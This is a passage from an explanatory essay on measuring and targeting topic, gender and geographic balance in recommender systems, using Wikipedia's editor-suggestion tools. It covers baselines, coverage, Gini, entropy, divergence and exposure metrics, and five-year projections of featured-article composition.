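For gender, they replaced world population with near-equality, at 49.5% each for women and men and 1% for other gender identities.

Their data on Asia and Europe can illustrate how much the choice matters. Asia has 60% of the world's population and Europe 10%, but English Wikipedia had about 601,000 articles connected with Asia and 1.29 million connected with Europe. Suppose that two recommenders each suggest 100 articles, all about one of these two continents. A suggests 40 articles about Asia and 60 about Europe, while B suggests 70 about Asia and 30 about Europe. The targets below count only these two continents and treat the whole encyclopedia as relevant:

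| Baseline | Target for Asia | A misses by | B misses by | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus as it stands | 31.8% | 8.2 points | 38.2 points | A |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 points | 20 points | A |
| Average of corpus and population | 58.5% | 18.5 points | 11.5 points | B |
| World population | 85.3% | 45.3 points | 15.3 points | B |

A already suggests too many articles about Asia if the standard is the existing corpus, but fewer than half as many as it should if the standard is world population. The compromise still requires a choice, because there is no particular reason to give its two parts equal weight. If population counted for 40% instead of 50%, the target for Asia would be 53.2%, and A would be better than B.

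Population is also a poor guide for many subjects. About 42% of the articles in the data had no known region, and dividing articles about galaxies or chemical elements among continents by population would make little sense.

Another option is to follow reader demand. Houtti and colleagues ranked articles by their views in the year to July 2020. Women were the subjects of 32% of the biographies among the 50,000 most viewed articles, compared with 18.5% of all biographies on English Wikipedia. During the SuggestBot experiment, women's share of the recommended biographies that editors worked on rose from about 30% to 40.5%. The initial 30% was well above women's share of the corpus, slightly below their share under reader demand and far below equality. The final 40.5% was above their share under reader demand but still below equality.

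Reader demand is an attractive baseline because people write an encyclopedia for others to read, but views favour popular culture and the news. The three people among the ten most viewed articles were Kobe Bryant, Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein. Houtti and colleagues speculate that readers may care less about the quality of an article they open out of boredom than of one they need for work. Reader demand would also help women's biographies more than articles about poorer countries. About 78% of views of English Wikipedia in July 2020 came from the Global North, and the most viewed articles lean heavily towards it.

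The choice of dimensions matters too. Ekstrand and colleagues started with gender and geography because the data were good and people had clearer expectations about what fairer coverage would look like. They note that these may not be the most important dimensions, and that religion, sexuality, culture and race are generally harder to label or to connect to a goal. The following year, they kept the principle of averaging and added several dimensions, including people's occupations, the age of the topic and the popularity of the article (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*). The combined categories numbered more than 11 million, too many for people to debate a target for each, so some general formula has to set most of the targets.

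A Wikimedia Foundation researcher had the same difficulty in late 2021 while developing ways to evaluate the organisation's recommenders. The researcher wrote in a work log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recommendation Equity*, that a "representative" sample of Wikipedia's content sounds simple but is quite difficult to define.

### Whether a few hundred editors can speak for Wikipedia

The editors who shape the Vital Articles list are a small and unusual group. Houtti and colleagues identified 794 who had ever taken part in its discussions. These editors had made a median of 6,419 edits, compared with 2 for all registered accounts. Houtti and colleagues also found that only 7.1% of those who stated a gender were women, compared with 12.9% on Wikipedia as a whole and about 30% among daily readers.

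The 7.1% figure may be too low. Elsewhere in the study, Houtti and colleagues count 56 women, which is 7.1% of all 794 participants. But only 40% of participants stated a gender, and 56 is about 18% of that group. At 18%, women would still be a small minority, but their share would be higher than on Wikipedia as a whole instead of lower.

This imbalance would matter less if the participants reliably acted on the values they express. But women were only 8.9% of the people at level 3 in 2020, and Grnrchst (2023), in *WikiProject Women in Green*, counted about 9% three years later. One likely reason is that somebody has to think of an article and argue for it before it can be added. In the second project, an editor was surprised that Menstruation was missing, but admitted that as one of the 90% of editors who are men, "I wouldn't have even thought to add it".

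The study also provides no weights for the criteria, a problem that a more representative group would not have solved. Houtti and colleagues deliberately avoid treating the number of mentions as a measure of importance, and suggest that a large survey of editors could provide the weights. Without weights, an evaluator can use the criteria to decide what to consider, but not to determine which of two imperfect pools is better.

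One reasonable reply to these objections draws on research by Bryant and colleagues, cited by Houtti and colleagues, which found that newcomers mostly correct individual articles, while experienced editors come to care about the encyclopedia as a whole. This is a good reason to ask experienced editors which considerations matter, but a weaker reason to let them decide, on behalf of readers and newer editors, how much each one should count.

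Having no explicit target would not be neutral either. A recommender that learns from past edits favours the interests of the people who edited most, and one that follows pageviews favours those of the people who read most. Editors can at least read the arguments behind the Vital Articles list and challenge them. The people who compiled the list also gave more space to the Global South than a ranking by pageviews would have, even though most Wikipedia editors live in the Global North.

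### Consulting more of the people affected

Burke and colleagues offer a more general answer, which they call multistakeholder evaluation. It assesses recommendations from the point of view of several groups, including the people who receive them, those who supply the items, the organisation that runs the system and others it affects indirectly. For instance, children have a stake in a system that recommends children's books to teachers, and Wikipedia's readers have a stake in one that suggests work to editors.

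The method has four stages. Evaluators identify the groups, find out what each one values, turn those values into metrics and, if they need an overall score, combine the metrics. They then ask members of each group whether the metrics reflect their goals. Evaluators can go back a stage, for example if they discover a group they had missed.

The last stage deals with missing weights. Stakeholders and experts can choose weights directly, or they can turn some goals into constraints, much as the EU did with its 30% share. Evaluators can also show experts pairs of results, ask which is better overall and infer the weights from the answers. If Wikipedia's editors preferred the broader mixture in the earlier military history example, their choice would imply a $\lambda$ of at least about 0.005 under the square-root credit. Further comparisons would narrow the range, but different editors' choices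 would probably imply different values, which someone would have to reconcile.

The method is less helpful on who should take part. Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the organisation that runs the platform, since it is the most likely to know whom the system affects. This is practical, but it gives that organisation a lot of influence over who gets a say. To limit this influence, they recommend a diverse set of participants and draw on theories of deliberative democracy, in which people work out their values partly through discussion. However, their examples are hypothetical, and they cite research in which practitioners reported little leeway for broad consultation even when they thought it would be valuable.

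Wikipedia might avoid some of these difficulties by having many targets. The work log on Wikimedia Phabricator recommends connecting recommenders to campaigns, in which volunteers organise around a shared goal, as the best long-term way to align recommendations with the movement's aims for fairer content. A campaign for women's biographies could then set a target for its own participants, who would have accepted the aim by joining. Large campaigns would still influence the encyclopedia more than small ones, so someone would need to check what the campaigns were adding overall.

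## Measuring the composition of all recommendations together

Whoever sets the target, checking recommendations against it starts with a count. An evaluator puts all users' lists into one pool and counts how often each item or topic appears. Suppose five editors get two suggestions each, in this order:

| | First suggestion | Second suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | Military history | Military history |
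| Editor 2 | Military history | Music |
| Editor 3 | Military history | Music |
| Editor 4 | Military history | Medicine |
| Editor 5 | Military history | Geography |

Of the ten suggestions, 60% are about military history, 20% about music, 10% about medicine, 10% about geography and 0% about film, the fifth topic. An item that belongs to several topics can count partly towards each. Ekstrand and colleagues do this with films, so a film that is both a comedy and a drama adds half to each genre.

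### Four scores for one pool

The simplest score is catalogue coverage, the fraction of topics or items that appear at least once. If $c_k$ is the number of suggestions on topic $k$ and $n$ is the number of topics,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of topics with } c_k > 0}{n} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

*Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) points out that coverage is misleading when a platform has far more users than items, because an item recommended once counts as much as one recommended a thousand times. A shop that recommends ten of its 1,000 products to each of a million customers makes ten million recommendations. It could reach full coverage by recommending 990 products once each and giving the other ten the remaining 99.99% of recommendations.

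Real recommenders show a milder form of this. In an earlier version of their comparison of film recommenders, Jannach and colleagues found two methods with almost the same coverage, 860 and 868 of the 963 films. But the 100 most recommended films made up 88% of the first method's recommendations and 61% of the second's.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes account of such differences. It is 0 when every topic gets the same number of suggestions, and it rises as a few topics take more of the total. With the counts sorted from smallest to largest as $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

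$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,x_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}$$

The sorted counts in the example are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, and the formula multiplies them by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The numerator is −2 + 4 + 24 = 26 and the denominator is 5 × 10 = 50, so the Gini coefficient is 0.52. With five topics, the highest possible value is 0.8, which occurs when one topic gets all the recommendations.

Entropy measures how evenly the pool is spread, using each topic's share $p_k$:

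$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here the terms are 0.442 for military history, 0.464 for music and 0.332 each for medicine and geography, which add up to 1.57 bits. Five equal shares would give the maximum of 2.32 bits. Three equal shares would give 1.58, so the pool is about as varied as an even split between three topics. Film contributes nothing, but a program that applies the formula literally will fail on the logarithm of zero. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* reports this problem for every recommender on every dataset in its experiments, because some items never appeared. The usual solution is to leave those items out of the sum.

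The fourth score, Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the shares with a target composition. If $q_k$ is the target share for topic $k$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the pool matches the target exactly. If the target is 20% for each topic, military history adds 0.6 × log₂ 3 = 0.95, music adds 0, and medicine and geography each subtract 0.1. The total is 0.75 bits. When the target is equal shares, the divergence always equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, which here is 2.32 − 1.57.

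### Reading the scores together

Each score leaves something out. If the ten suggestions had been split 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0, two topics would have been missing instead of one, but the Gini coefficient would still have been 0.52. Coverage would have dropped to 0.6 and entropy to 1.49 bits. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* therefore uses coverage and the Gini coefficient together. However, according to a 2024 survey cited in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), studies often use such measures in isolation, and their results are fragmented.

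Papers also use different versions of the Gini formula, so readers can't compare coefficients from two papers without checking how each was calculated. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* calculates each user's Gini coefficient only over items that the user has consumed. Leaving out film in the same way would lower the example's coefficient from 0.52 to 0.40. *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation* (2020) divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ and subtracts the result from 1, so higher scores mean more equality. The original pool scores 0.35 on that version.

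Even with consistent formulas, the scores can give quite different impressions of the same recommender. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* compares seven recommenders on music data from Last.fm, with ten recommendations for each of 1,859 users from a catalogue of 2,823 items. Two of them, both based on neural networks, were equally accurate:

| | NGCF | MultiVAE |
|---|---|---|
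| nDCG | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Catalogue coverage | 40% | 68% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

All three measures of the pool favour MultiVAE. Judged on its own, though, MultiVAE looks fairly balanced by its coverage of 68% but very unbalanced by its Gini coefficient of 0.78. The three measures mostly rank the recommenders similarly, both on this dataset and on a set of film ratings. They are therefore more reliable for comparing two systems on the same data than for deciding whether one system is balanced enough.

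### Finding out which topic is missing

Suppose the recommender made the opposite mistake, with six suggestions about film and none about military history. Coverage, the Gini coefficient, entropy and divergence from equal shares would all stay the same, because they depend on the sizes of the shares and not on which topics have them. To tell the two pools apart, the evaluator needs a target with different shares for film and military history.

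Suppose the community has decided that military history is already in good shape and film is not. It wants 10% of suggestions to be about military history, 30% about film, and 20% about each of the other three topics.

| | Six on military history, none on film | Six on film, none on military history |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Entropy | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
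| Divergence from equal shares | 0.75 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Divergence from the community's target | 1.35 bits | 0.40 bits |

The second pool is much closer to what the community wants, and only the last row shows it.

The divergence doesn't show which topic is neglected. In the first pool, film's share is zero, so its term in the sum is also zero, and its absence raises the total only by increasing the other topics' shares. Reversing the formula to $D(q\,\|\,p)$ would make the divergence infinite whenever a wanted topic was missing, however small its target. The original formula also becomes infinite if even one suggestion falls in a topic with a target of zero. The plain differences between actual and target shares are therefore more useful for deciding what to change, while the divergence is useful mainly for ranking systems by how well they match the target overall.

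### Counting attention instead of appearances

A count treats the first and the last item in a list as equal. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose measuring each item's expected exposure instead. In the simpler of their two models, attention falls by a constant factor $\gamma$ with each step down the list. If the system shows ranking $\sigma$ with probability $\pi(\sigma)$, and item $d$ is at position $r_\sigma(d)$ in it, the item's expected exposure is

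$$\epsilon_d = \sum_{\sigma}\pi(\sigma)\,\gamma^{\,r_\sigma(d)-1}$$

Diaz and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in their experiments, so the second position gets half the attention of the first and the third gets a quarter.

If two articles, A and B, suit an editor equally well and the system always puts A first, A has an exposure of 1 and B has 0.5, although both appear in every list. If the system puts each article first half the time, both have an expected exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. nDCG is the same in both cases because the articles are equally relevant.

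Diaz and colleagues argue that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure. They measure a system's distance from this ideal by adding up the squared differences between each item's expected exposure and its ideal exposure. For the fixed order, the sum is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and for the alternating order it is 0. No fixed ranking of equally relevant items can achieve the ideal, because one of them has to come first. Equal exposure is not enough by itself, however, because a system that shuffled the whole catalogue at random would give every item the same expected exposure, but almost all of its recommendations would be irrelevant.

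A topic's share of a pool can differ noticeably when it is measured by exposure instead of by number of suggestions. In the example with five editors, military history has all five first places and one second place, which is 60% of the suggestions. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its exposure is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 out of a total of 7.5, or 73%. If every list were in the opposite order, military history would still have 60% of the suggestions, but with one first place and five second places, its exposure would be 3.5 out of 7.5, or 47%.

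*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) represents expected exposure on a whole platform as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each column's total is that item's exposure across all users.

The result depends on whether the evaluator adds up each item's exposure across users before scoring it. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* tests a measure that compares each item's exposure to each user with what a random ranking would give it, then averages the squared differences. On the Last.fm data, all seven recommenders scored 0.00097, including one that gave nearly everyone the same popular items, because every list has ten places with the same ten amounts of attention, whichever items fill them. A second measure adds up each item's exposure over all users first. On that measure, the popularity-based recommender was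 about 35 times as far from random exposure as MultiVAE.

Exposure scores have two weaknesses. One is that $\gamma$ is an assumption about how people read. At $\gamma = 0.9$, military history's share of exposure in the example falls from 73% to 62%, close to its share of the count. The choice of $\gamma$ can also change which system seems more accurate. In a test on film data, Ekstrand and colleagues found that one recommender was ahead when $\gamma$ was above about 0.72 and another was ahead below it. Evaluators should therefore estimate $\gamma$ from users' behaviour or report results for several values.

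The other weakness, shared by all pooled figures, is that the total stays the same even when items go to the wrong people. Diaz and colleagues therefore calculate exposure separately for each request.

### The effect of catalogue size and list length

All these scores depend on how many items or topics there are. Suppose Wikipedia's editors added five new topics to the classification in the example, and the recommender made the same ten suggestions, none of them from the new topics. Coverage would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.52 to 0.76. Entropy would stay at 1.57 bits, but its maximum would rise from 2.32 to 3.32.

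The number of recommendations also limits the coverage a system can achieve. Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, generated 50 recommendations for each of 1,000 users of Goodreads, a site for readers. One algorithm recommended 35,683 different books, equal to 71% of the number of recommendations but only about 3% of the 1.1 million books in the data. Even with no repeats, 50,000 recommendations could have covered at most 4.6% of the books.

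*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* works out these limits for $m$ users who each get $k$ different items from a catalogue of $n$:

| | Everyone gets the same $k$ items | The most even spread, with fewer places than items | The most even spread, with places that divide equally among the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $k/n$ | $km/n$ | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | $1-k/n$ | $1-km/n$ | 0 |
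| Entropy | $\log_2 k$ | $\log_2 km$ | $\log_2 n$ |

If an insurance company with 20 products recommended the same ten to everyone, its Gini coefficient would be 0.5, the worst possible for lists of ten. A film service that recommended the same ten of its 10,000 films to everyone would score 0.999, so 0.5 would be far from its worst case.

The thesis solves this problem by rescaling each score between the best and worst values that are possible for the catalogue and the lists:

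$$G' = \frac{G-G_{\text{best}}}{G_{\text{worst}}-G_{\text{best}}}$$

The insurance company and the film service would then both score 1. The correction made little difference on the thesis's datasets, which mostly have thousands of items. It matters most for small catalogues and for tests with few users. The limits in the table apply to items and not to topics, because a list can contain several articles on the same topic.

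### Gaps within categories and missing labels

A score for broad categories, like a target made up of shares, doesn't show gaps inside those categories. Suppose music and medicine each have 50 articles and each get 100 suggestions. The Gini coefficient between the two topics is 0 whether the music suggestions cover all 50 articles or are all for the same one.

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found a comparable problem with groups of users. They applied the same measures to groups and to individuals, using eight recommenders and three datasets, and showed that results could be very fair between groups but very unfair between individuals. In one example, two groups had average nDCG scores of 0.55 and 0.47. The Gini coefficient was only 0.037 between the groups, but 0.446 among the 912 individual users. They chose these two groups by hand to illustrate the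 point, and one had just 11 members, but averaging the scores in any group removes the variation inside it. When items are grouped by topic, an evaluator can reduce the problem by calculating a second score for the items within each topic.

Finer categories would also help, but they require more labels, and labels are often missing. Ekstrand and Kluver combined several public databases to find the gender of book authors, but succeeded for only about 35% of the Goodreads books (22% by men and 13% by women). Women wrote about 38% of the books with a known author gender. Their share of all the books could be anywhere from 13%, if men wrote all the unlabelled ones, to 78%, if women did. Ekstrand and Kluver do not know whether labels are missing more often for one gender. Their main source also recorded gender only as male, female or unknown, so it left out non-binary authors or mislabelled them.

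Missing labels can distort any score based only on the labelled part of a pool. If labels are more often missing for obscure authors, a recommender that promotes those authors may appear not to improve balance. Evaluators should therefore count unlabelled items as a separate category and, when a large share of items is unlabelled, calculate the score under both extreme assumptions about the missing labels.

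### Looking at the distribution behind an average

Ekstrand and colleagues compare two film recommenders to show why more detailed results are useful. They imagine a company that uses a nearest-neighbour method and is considering a newer one based on matrix factorisation, which describes each user and film with a short list of numbers. Across 1,500 test users, the average accuracy score was 0.057 for the current method and 0.061 for the newer one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that looked only at the averages might have rejected the newer method.

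The old method gave women noticeably worse recommendations than men, and the new one closed the gap without making men's recommendations worse on average. It also spread exposure more equally among films. The divergence in exposure by genre from an ideal system, which gives equal exposure to all the films relevant to a user, fell from 0.3563 to 0.0017. However, about 30% of users got worse recommendations than before.

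Ekstrand and colleagues then repeated the experiment 50 times with different test data and starting values. The overall gain in accuracy was unstable, but the reduction in the gap between women and men was consistent. They also warn against searching through many results for one that looks good. Evaluators would be sensible to choose the groups and measures before seeing the results.

### What to report beside accuracy

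For the five editors, the most useful addition to nDCG would be a table of topics, here with the community's target and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Topic | Share of suggestions | Share of exposure | Target | Exposure compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military history | 60% | 73% | 10% | +63 points |
| Music | 20% | 13% | 20% | −7 points |
| Medicine | 10% | 7% | 20% | −13 points |
| Geography | 10% | 7% | 20% | −13 points |
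| Film | 0% | 0% | 30% | −30 points |

This table shows that the system neglects film most and that the order of the lists worsens the excess of military history. On a real platform, the table would also need a row for unlabelled items. Coverage, the Gini coefficient, entropy and divergence could follow, each with its formula and the best and worst possible values for that catalogue.

A Lorenz curve would show how exposure is distributed among items. To draw one, the evaluator sorts the items from least to most exposed and plots the running total of exposure. The curve might show, for instance, that the less exposed half of a catalogue gets 2% of the exposure. For users, the report could give the average, the median and the results for the worst-served tenth, along with the proportion who would be better or worse off under a new system. Repeating the test would show which differences are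 stable.

These figures can affect routine decisions, such as when to stop training. When Jannach and colleagues trained one of their film recommenders, its prediction error stopped improving after about 50 rounds. Its Gini coefficient kept falling until about 120 rounds, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have stopped while the recommendations were still concentrated on a small part of the catalogue. Detailed results take up more pages. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest researchers keep the main results in the paper and put the full distributions in a supplement, and that companies use standard templates to produce longer internal reports.

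## From what is recommended to what the collection becomes

Topic shares like these describe what a recommender system suggests, whereas a target usually concerns the encyclopedia itself. Houtti and colleagues point out that if more editors care about military history than about LGBT issues, military history will still get more work even when both topics get equal numbers of suggestions. An evaluator therefore has to track whether editors act on the suggestions.

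### Seven stages

The Wikimedia Foundation researcher who kept the log on Wikimedia Phabricator divided this path into seven stages. The researcher separated the stages that the Foundation can change from those that belong to editors, where it can only offer support. Applied to Wikipedia's tools, the division looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What can shift the composition | Who mainly controls it |
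|---|---|---|
| Existing content | Which articles volunteers have already written | Past editors |
| Eligible candidates | Rules such as "only articles without an image" | Developers, and editors who label articles |
| Ranked selection | Choosing at random, by popularity or by an editor's interests | Developers |
| Impression | Which suggestions editors actually see | Developers, and editors who set filters |
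| Click | Which suggestions appeal to editors | Editors |
| Edit | Which tasks editors finish | Editors |
| Cumulative impact | How much all the edits add to each kind of article | Editors as a group |

Shifts at different stages multiply. For biographies, let $W$ and $M$ be the numbers about women and men. Let $r_k$ be the proportion of women's biographies that get through step $k$, divided by the same proportion for men's. There are five steps between the existing content and the edit, so

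$$\frac{W_{\text{edited}}}{M_{\text{edited}}} = \frac{W_{\text{existing}}}{M_{\text{existing}}}\times r_1\times r_2\times r_3\times r_4\times r_5$$

Suppose there are 20 biographies of women for every 80 of men, a ratio of 0.25. If the ranking makes women's biographies twice as likely to be selected as men's, the ratio rises to 0.5, and women are the subjects of a third of the suggestions. If editors are then half as likely to click on women's biographies as on men's, the ratio returns to 0.25. The new ranking would seem to have worked if an evaluator looked only at the suggestions, and to have had no effect if they looked only at the edits.

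### Suggested Edits and Newcomer Tasks

The researcher first audited Suggested Edits, a feature of Wikipedia's phone apps that offers quick tasks. *Measure equity impact of current recommender systems*, an earlier Wikimedia Foundation log, describes the method, which compares the gender and geography of the existing content, the eligible items, the recommendations and the edits. The usage data included 28,331 edits made since May 2020 to images connected with Wikipedia articles.

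Suggested Edits chose its items largely at random, so its recommendations were as heavily skewed towards men, the United States and the United Kingdom as the content they came from. The favoured countries varied by language, with Japan ahead on Japanese Wikipedia and Germany on German Wikipedia. Editors did not seem to add bias of their own, and the gender of the person an item was about made no apparent difference to whether they made an edit.

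The researcher concluded that random selection reinforces the status quo, even though it gives every article the same chance of being chosen. For example, if a tool improves a tenth of 80 men's biographies and a tenth of 20 women's, it improves eight articles about men and two about women. The proportions stay the same, but the gap in the number of improved articles grows by six.

Editors added no further bias, which is encouraging for designers because it suggests that a more balanced selection would have led to more balanced edits. But this may be true only of small tasks, since someone who doesn't mind whose picture they work on might be much choosier about whose biography they spend an evening on.

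Newcomer Tasks, which suggests simple edits to new editors on their homepage, works differently. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Newcomer tasks* explains that, for the first version, the developers decided to find articles through maintenance templates, which are notices that volunteers put on articles with a particular problem, such as missing references. Which articles it can suggest therefore depends on where volunteers have placed notices as well as on where the problems are. Newcomers can then narrow the suggestions by topic.

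The Wikimedia Foundation's research report for June to December 2021 summarised its audit of Newcomer Tasks, which let editors of the Arabic, Persian, French and Russian editions choose topics such as art or sports. Their choices made the gender distribution of the edited articles slightly more even but introduced new geographic biases. Topic filters carry this risk because each topic has its own mix of men, women and countries. Editors were also somewhat selective about geography when deciding which suggestions to act on, which had not been the case with Suggested Edits. The Foundation inferred that closing geographic gaps depends on attracting a more diverse community of editors.

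In a later log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the researcher concluded more broadly from this work that design choices can affect the gender balance of edits, but that the geographic balance is harder to change. Interventions have succeeded in getting editors to work on articles about women. But people tend to edit what they know, and they usually know their own part of the world best.

The usual test of how a tool affects editors would not have shown any of this. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) evaluated the newcomer homepage in a large controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias. They found modest gains, and whether the homepage helped newcomers depended on their context.

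### When suitable articles run out

Even when developers try to change the mixture, they may not have enough eligible articles. This happened during preparations for the SuggestBot experiment that Houtti and colleagues ran in late 2022. According to the project's log, the Wikimedia Foundation's *SuggestBot Experimentation*, the team first tried to rebalance the suggestions by adjusting the weights in a ranking algorithm. Several weighting schemes barely changed the mixture, so the team switched to the simple filters already described, for women's biographies and for the Global South, the Wikimedia Foundation's term for developing countries.

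If SuggestBot could not find a suitable article, it made an ordinary suggestion instead. The team tested this on 840 suggestions for about ten users:

| Type of suggestion | Planned share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | about 50% |
| Filtered by gender | 34.3% | about 15–17% |
| Filtered by region | 22.9% | about 15–17% |
| Filtered by selected WikiProjects | 22.9% | about 15–17% |

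WikiProjects are groups of volunteers who organise work on a subject. The gender filter failed roughly half the time. A developer who knew only the planned shares would have greatly overestimated how much the filters changed the suggestions.

The Foundation ran into a similar shortage when it combined image suggestions with an edit-a-thon, an event where people edit Wikipedia together. According to the log on Wikimedia Phabricator, filtering by country made it possible to hold events that would otherwise have been difficult to organise. But for some countries, Spanish Wikipedia barely had enough suitable articles for a large group to work without getting in each other's way. Searching for any article that mentioned a country, such as Argentina, returned far too many irrelevant ones.

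### Four rankings followed for five years

Houtti and colleagues estimated the cumulative impact of different priorities by imagining that editors followed them perfectly. Articles with Wikipedia's highest quality rating are called featured articles, and their number on English Wikipedia grew by 1,257 between July 2015 and July 2020. The projection adds another 1,257 by July 2025, always taking the highest-priority articles that are not yet featured. It compares four ways of setting priorities:

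- PageRank, an algorithm originally for web pages, which scores an article highly if many other high-scoring articles link to it
- Pageviews, the number of visits in the year to July 2020
- Edit count, the number of edits by registered users, excluding bots
- The Vital Articles list

The first three rankings have five levels, sized like those of the Vital Articles list, and editors finish each level before starting the next.

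The rankings favour different subjects. PageRank ranks countries and cities highest, mainly because other Wikipedia articles link to them so often. Articles about towns link to their country, and biographies link to a place of birth. Ranking by pageviews favours people and popular culture. Edit count also favours countries, followed by narrower interests such as rock music, animation and professional wrestling. The Vital Articles list favours broad academic subjects, with anthropology, philosophy and the history of science at the top.

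Women were the subjects of 15.4% of featured biographies in July 2020. The projection changes that share as follows:

| Ranking | Women's share of biographies in the ranking's top 50,000 articles | Women's share of featured biographies after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pageviews | 32% | 21.4% |
| Edit count | Above 18.5% | 16.4% |
| PageRank | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| Vital Articles | 16.5% | 14.7% |

The size of each change depends on how many biographies a ranking adds and what share of them are about women. Suppose there are 1,000 featured biographies, 154 of them about women. Adding 100 biographies, 32% of them about women, would raise women's share to 16.9%. Adding 500 in the same proportion would raise it to 20.9%. Pageviews has a large effect partly because it places many biographies near the top. Far fewer of PageRank's top 50,000 articles are biographies, only 13.5%, so its strong bias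 towards men affects women's share less than one might expect.

Following the Vital Articles list would initially lower women's share of featured biographies, even though women have 16.5% of the biographies on the list and only 15.4% of featured biographies. Editors would start at the top of the list, where women have a smaller share. The first two levels have no biographies, and women have only 8.9% of those at level 3 and 10.8% of those at level 4. At the projected rate, editors would need about four decades to reach level 5, where the effect would begin to reverse. An evaluator who measured the composition of the whole list, without considering the order in which editors would use it, would get the direction of the change wrong.

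### The different order for geography

All four rankings would modestly increase the share of featured articles about the Global South. Pageviews, the best ranking for women's biographies, would do the least for geographical balance. PageRank would raise the Global South's share the most, even though it would slightly reduce women's share of biographies. In this table, the figures for the Global North, meaning developed countries, come from subtracting the other two shares from 100%:

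| Featured articles | Global South | Global North | Neither region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 3.9% | 37.2% | 58.9% |
| After five years of PageRank | 5.7% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| After five years of Vital Articles | 4.4% | 32.5% | 63.1% |

The last column covers articles such as Earth and Science. The collection starts with 5,822 featured articles and ends with 7,079, so we can estimate from the percentages how many articles each ranking would add. PageRank would add about 175 articles on the Global South and 660 on the Global North. Vital Articles would add only about 85 on the Global South and 135 on the Global North, and the other 1,040 or so would belong to neither.

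Whether Vital Articles is good for geographical balance therefore depends on how one measures it. Under Vital Articles, the Global South would get about 38% of the new articles that belong to one region, compared with 21% under PageRank. But PageRank would add twice as many articles about the Global South. It would also leave the Global South with a slightly higher share of all featured articles that belong to one region, 12.5% against 11.9%, up from 9.5% in 2020. The GroupLens research group's own summary, *What Wikipedians Want (but Struggle) to Prioritize* (2022), calls Vital Articles a great tool for increasing geographical parity. This is a fair description of the list, but it overstates what following the list for five years would achieve.

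These projections show the bias of each ranking, but they are not forecasts. No ranking fully determines which articles volunteers work on, and whether editors accept suggestions is a separate question. If only a tenth of the new featured articles followed pageviews and the rest resembled the existing ones, women's share would rise by roughly 0.6 percentage points instead of 6. The projections also keep the rankings fixed, although news changes what people read and editors keep revising the Vital Articles list. The five projected years ended in July 2025, so the projections now compare four policies that Wikipedia could have followed from 2020.

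### Why a list made by supporters of balance has so few women

Gender balance was one of the main concerns in discussions of the Vital Articles list, yet of the four rankings, that list would reduce women's share of featured biographies the most. Houtti and colleagues were surprised by how few women it included at the higher levels. They attribute this to self-focus bias, which Hecht and Gergle had documented among Wikipedia's editors: people tend to contribute mostly content that relates to themselves. Few participants in the project are women, and people are more likely to propose subjects they already follow closely, so participants can sincerely support gender balance and still propose mostly men.

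This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the list's geographic coverage well. In a 2011 survey of Wikipedia editors, India was the only Global South country among the ten with the most participants, and it accounted for just 3% of participants. If editors simply promoted what was close to them, the list should have neglected the Global South. Instead, among articles that belong to one region, the Global South has a much larger share in the list than in the other three rankings.

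Houtti and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Gender may cause more self-focus than geography does, or the editors' preference for subjects of enduring significance may itself favour men. Power has moved between regions over the centuries, and ancient Egypt, in what is now the Global South, was once a great power, but women have had little power in almost every period. If the second reason is correct, the list might have few women even if half the participants were women. Houtti and colleagues consider it a plausible partial explanation that needs more study.

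Editors mostly decide on one article, or one exchange of articles, at a time, and this may also contribute, although the study did not test this interpretation. Suppose a list has ten places for musicians, and every editor would like at least three to go to women. For each place, they compare the most famous remaining man with the most famous remaining woman, and each time the man is slightly more famous. If they decide each case on fame, they will choose ten men, even though none of them wanted that result.

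Real discussions are less mechanical, since editors can raise balance in any of them, as one did in preferring Édith Piaf to Michael Jackson. But editors never have to vote on the overall share of women, and the project's quotas are for subjects, not gender. Deciding on articles one at a time can't be the whole explanation, because editors decide on articles about different countries the same way.

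An experiment could help separate these causes. If the same editors chose many more women when they first had to agree on an overall share of women, the procedure would be partly responsible. If a group with equal numbers of women and men chose many more women under the present procedure, that would support self-focus bias. If neither change made much difference, the most likely cause would be the standard of historical importance.

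### Women's biographies in 2026

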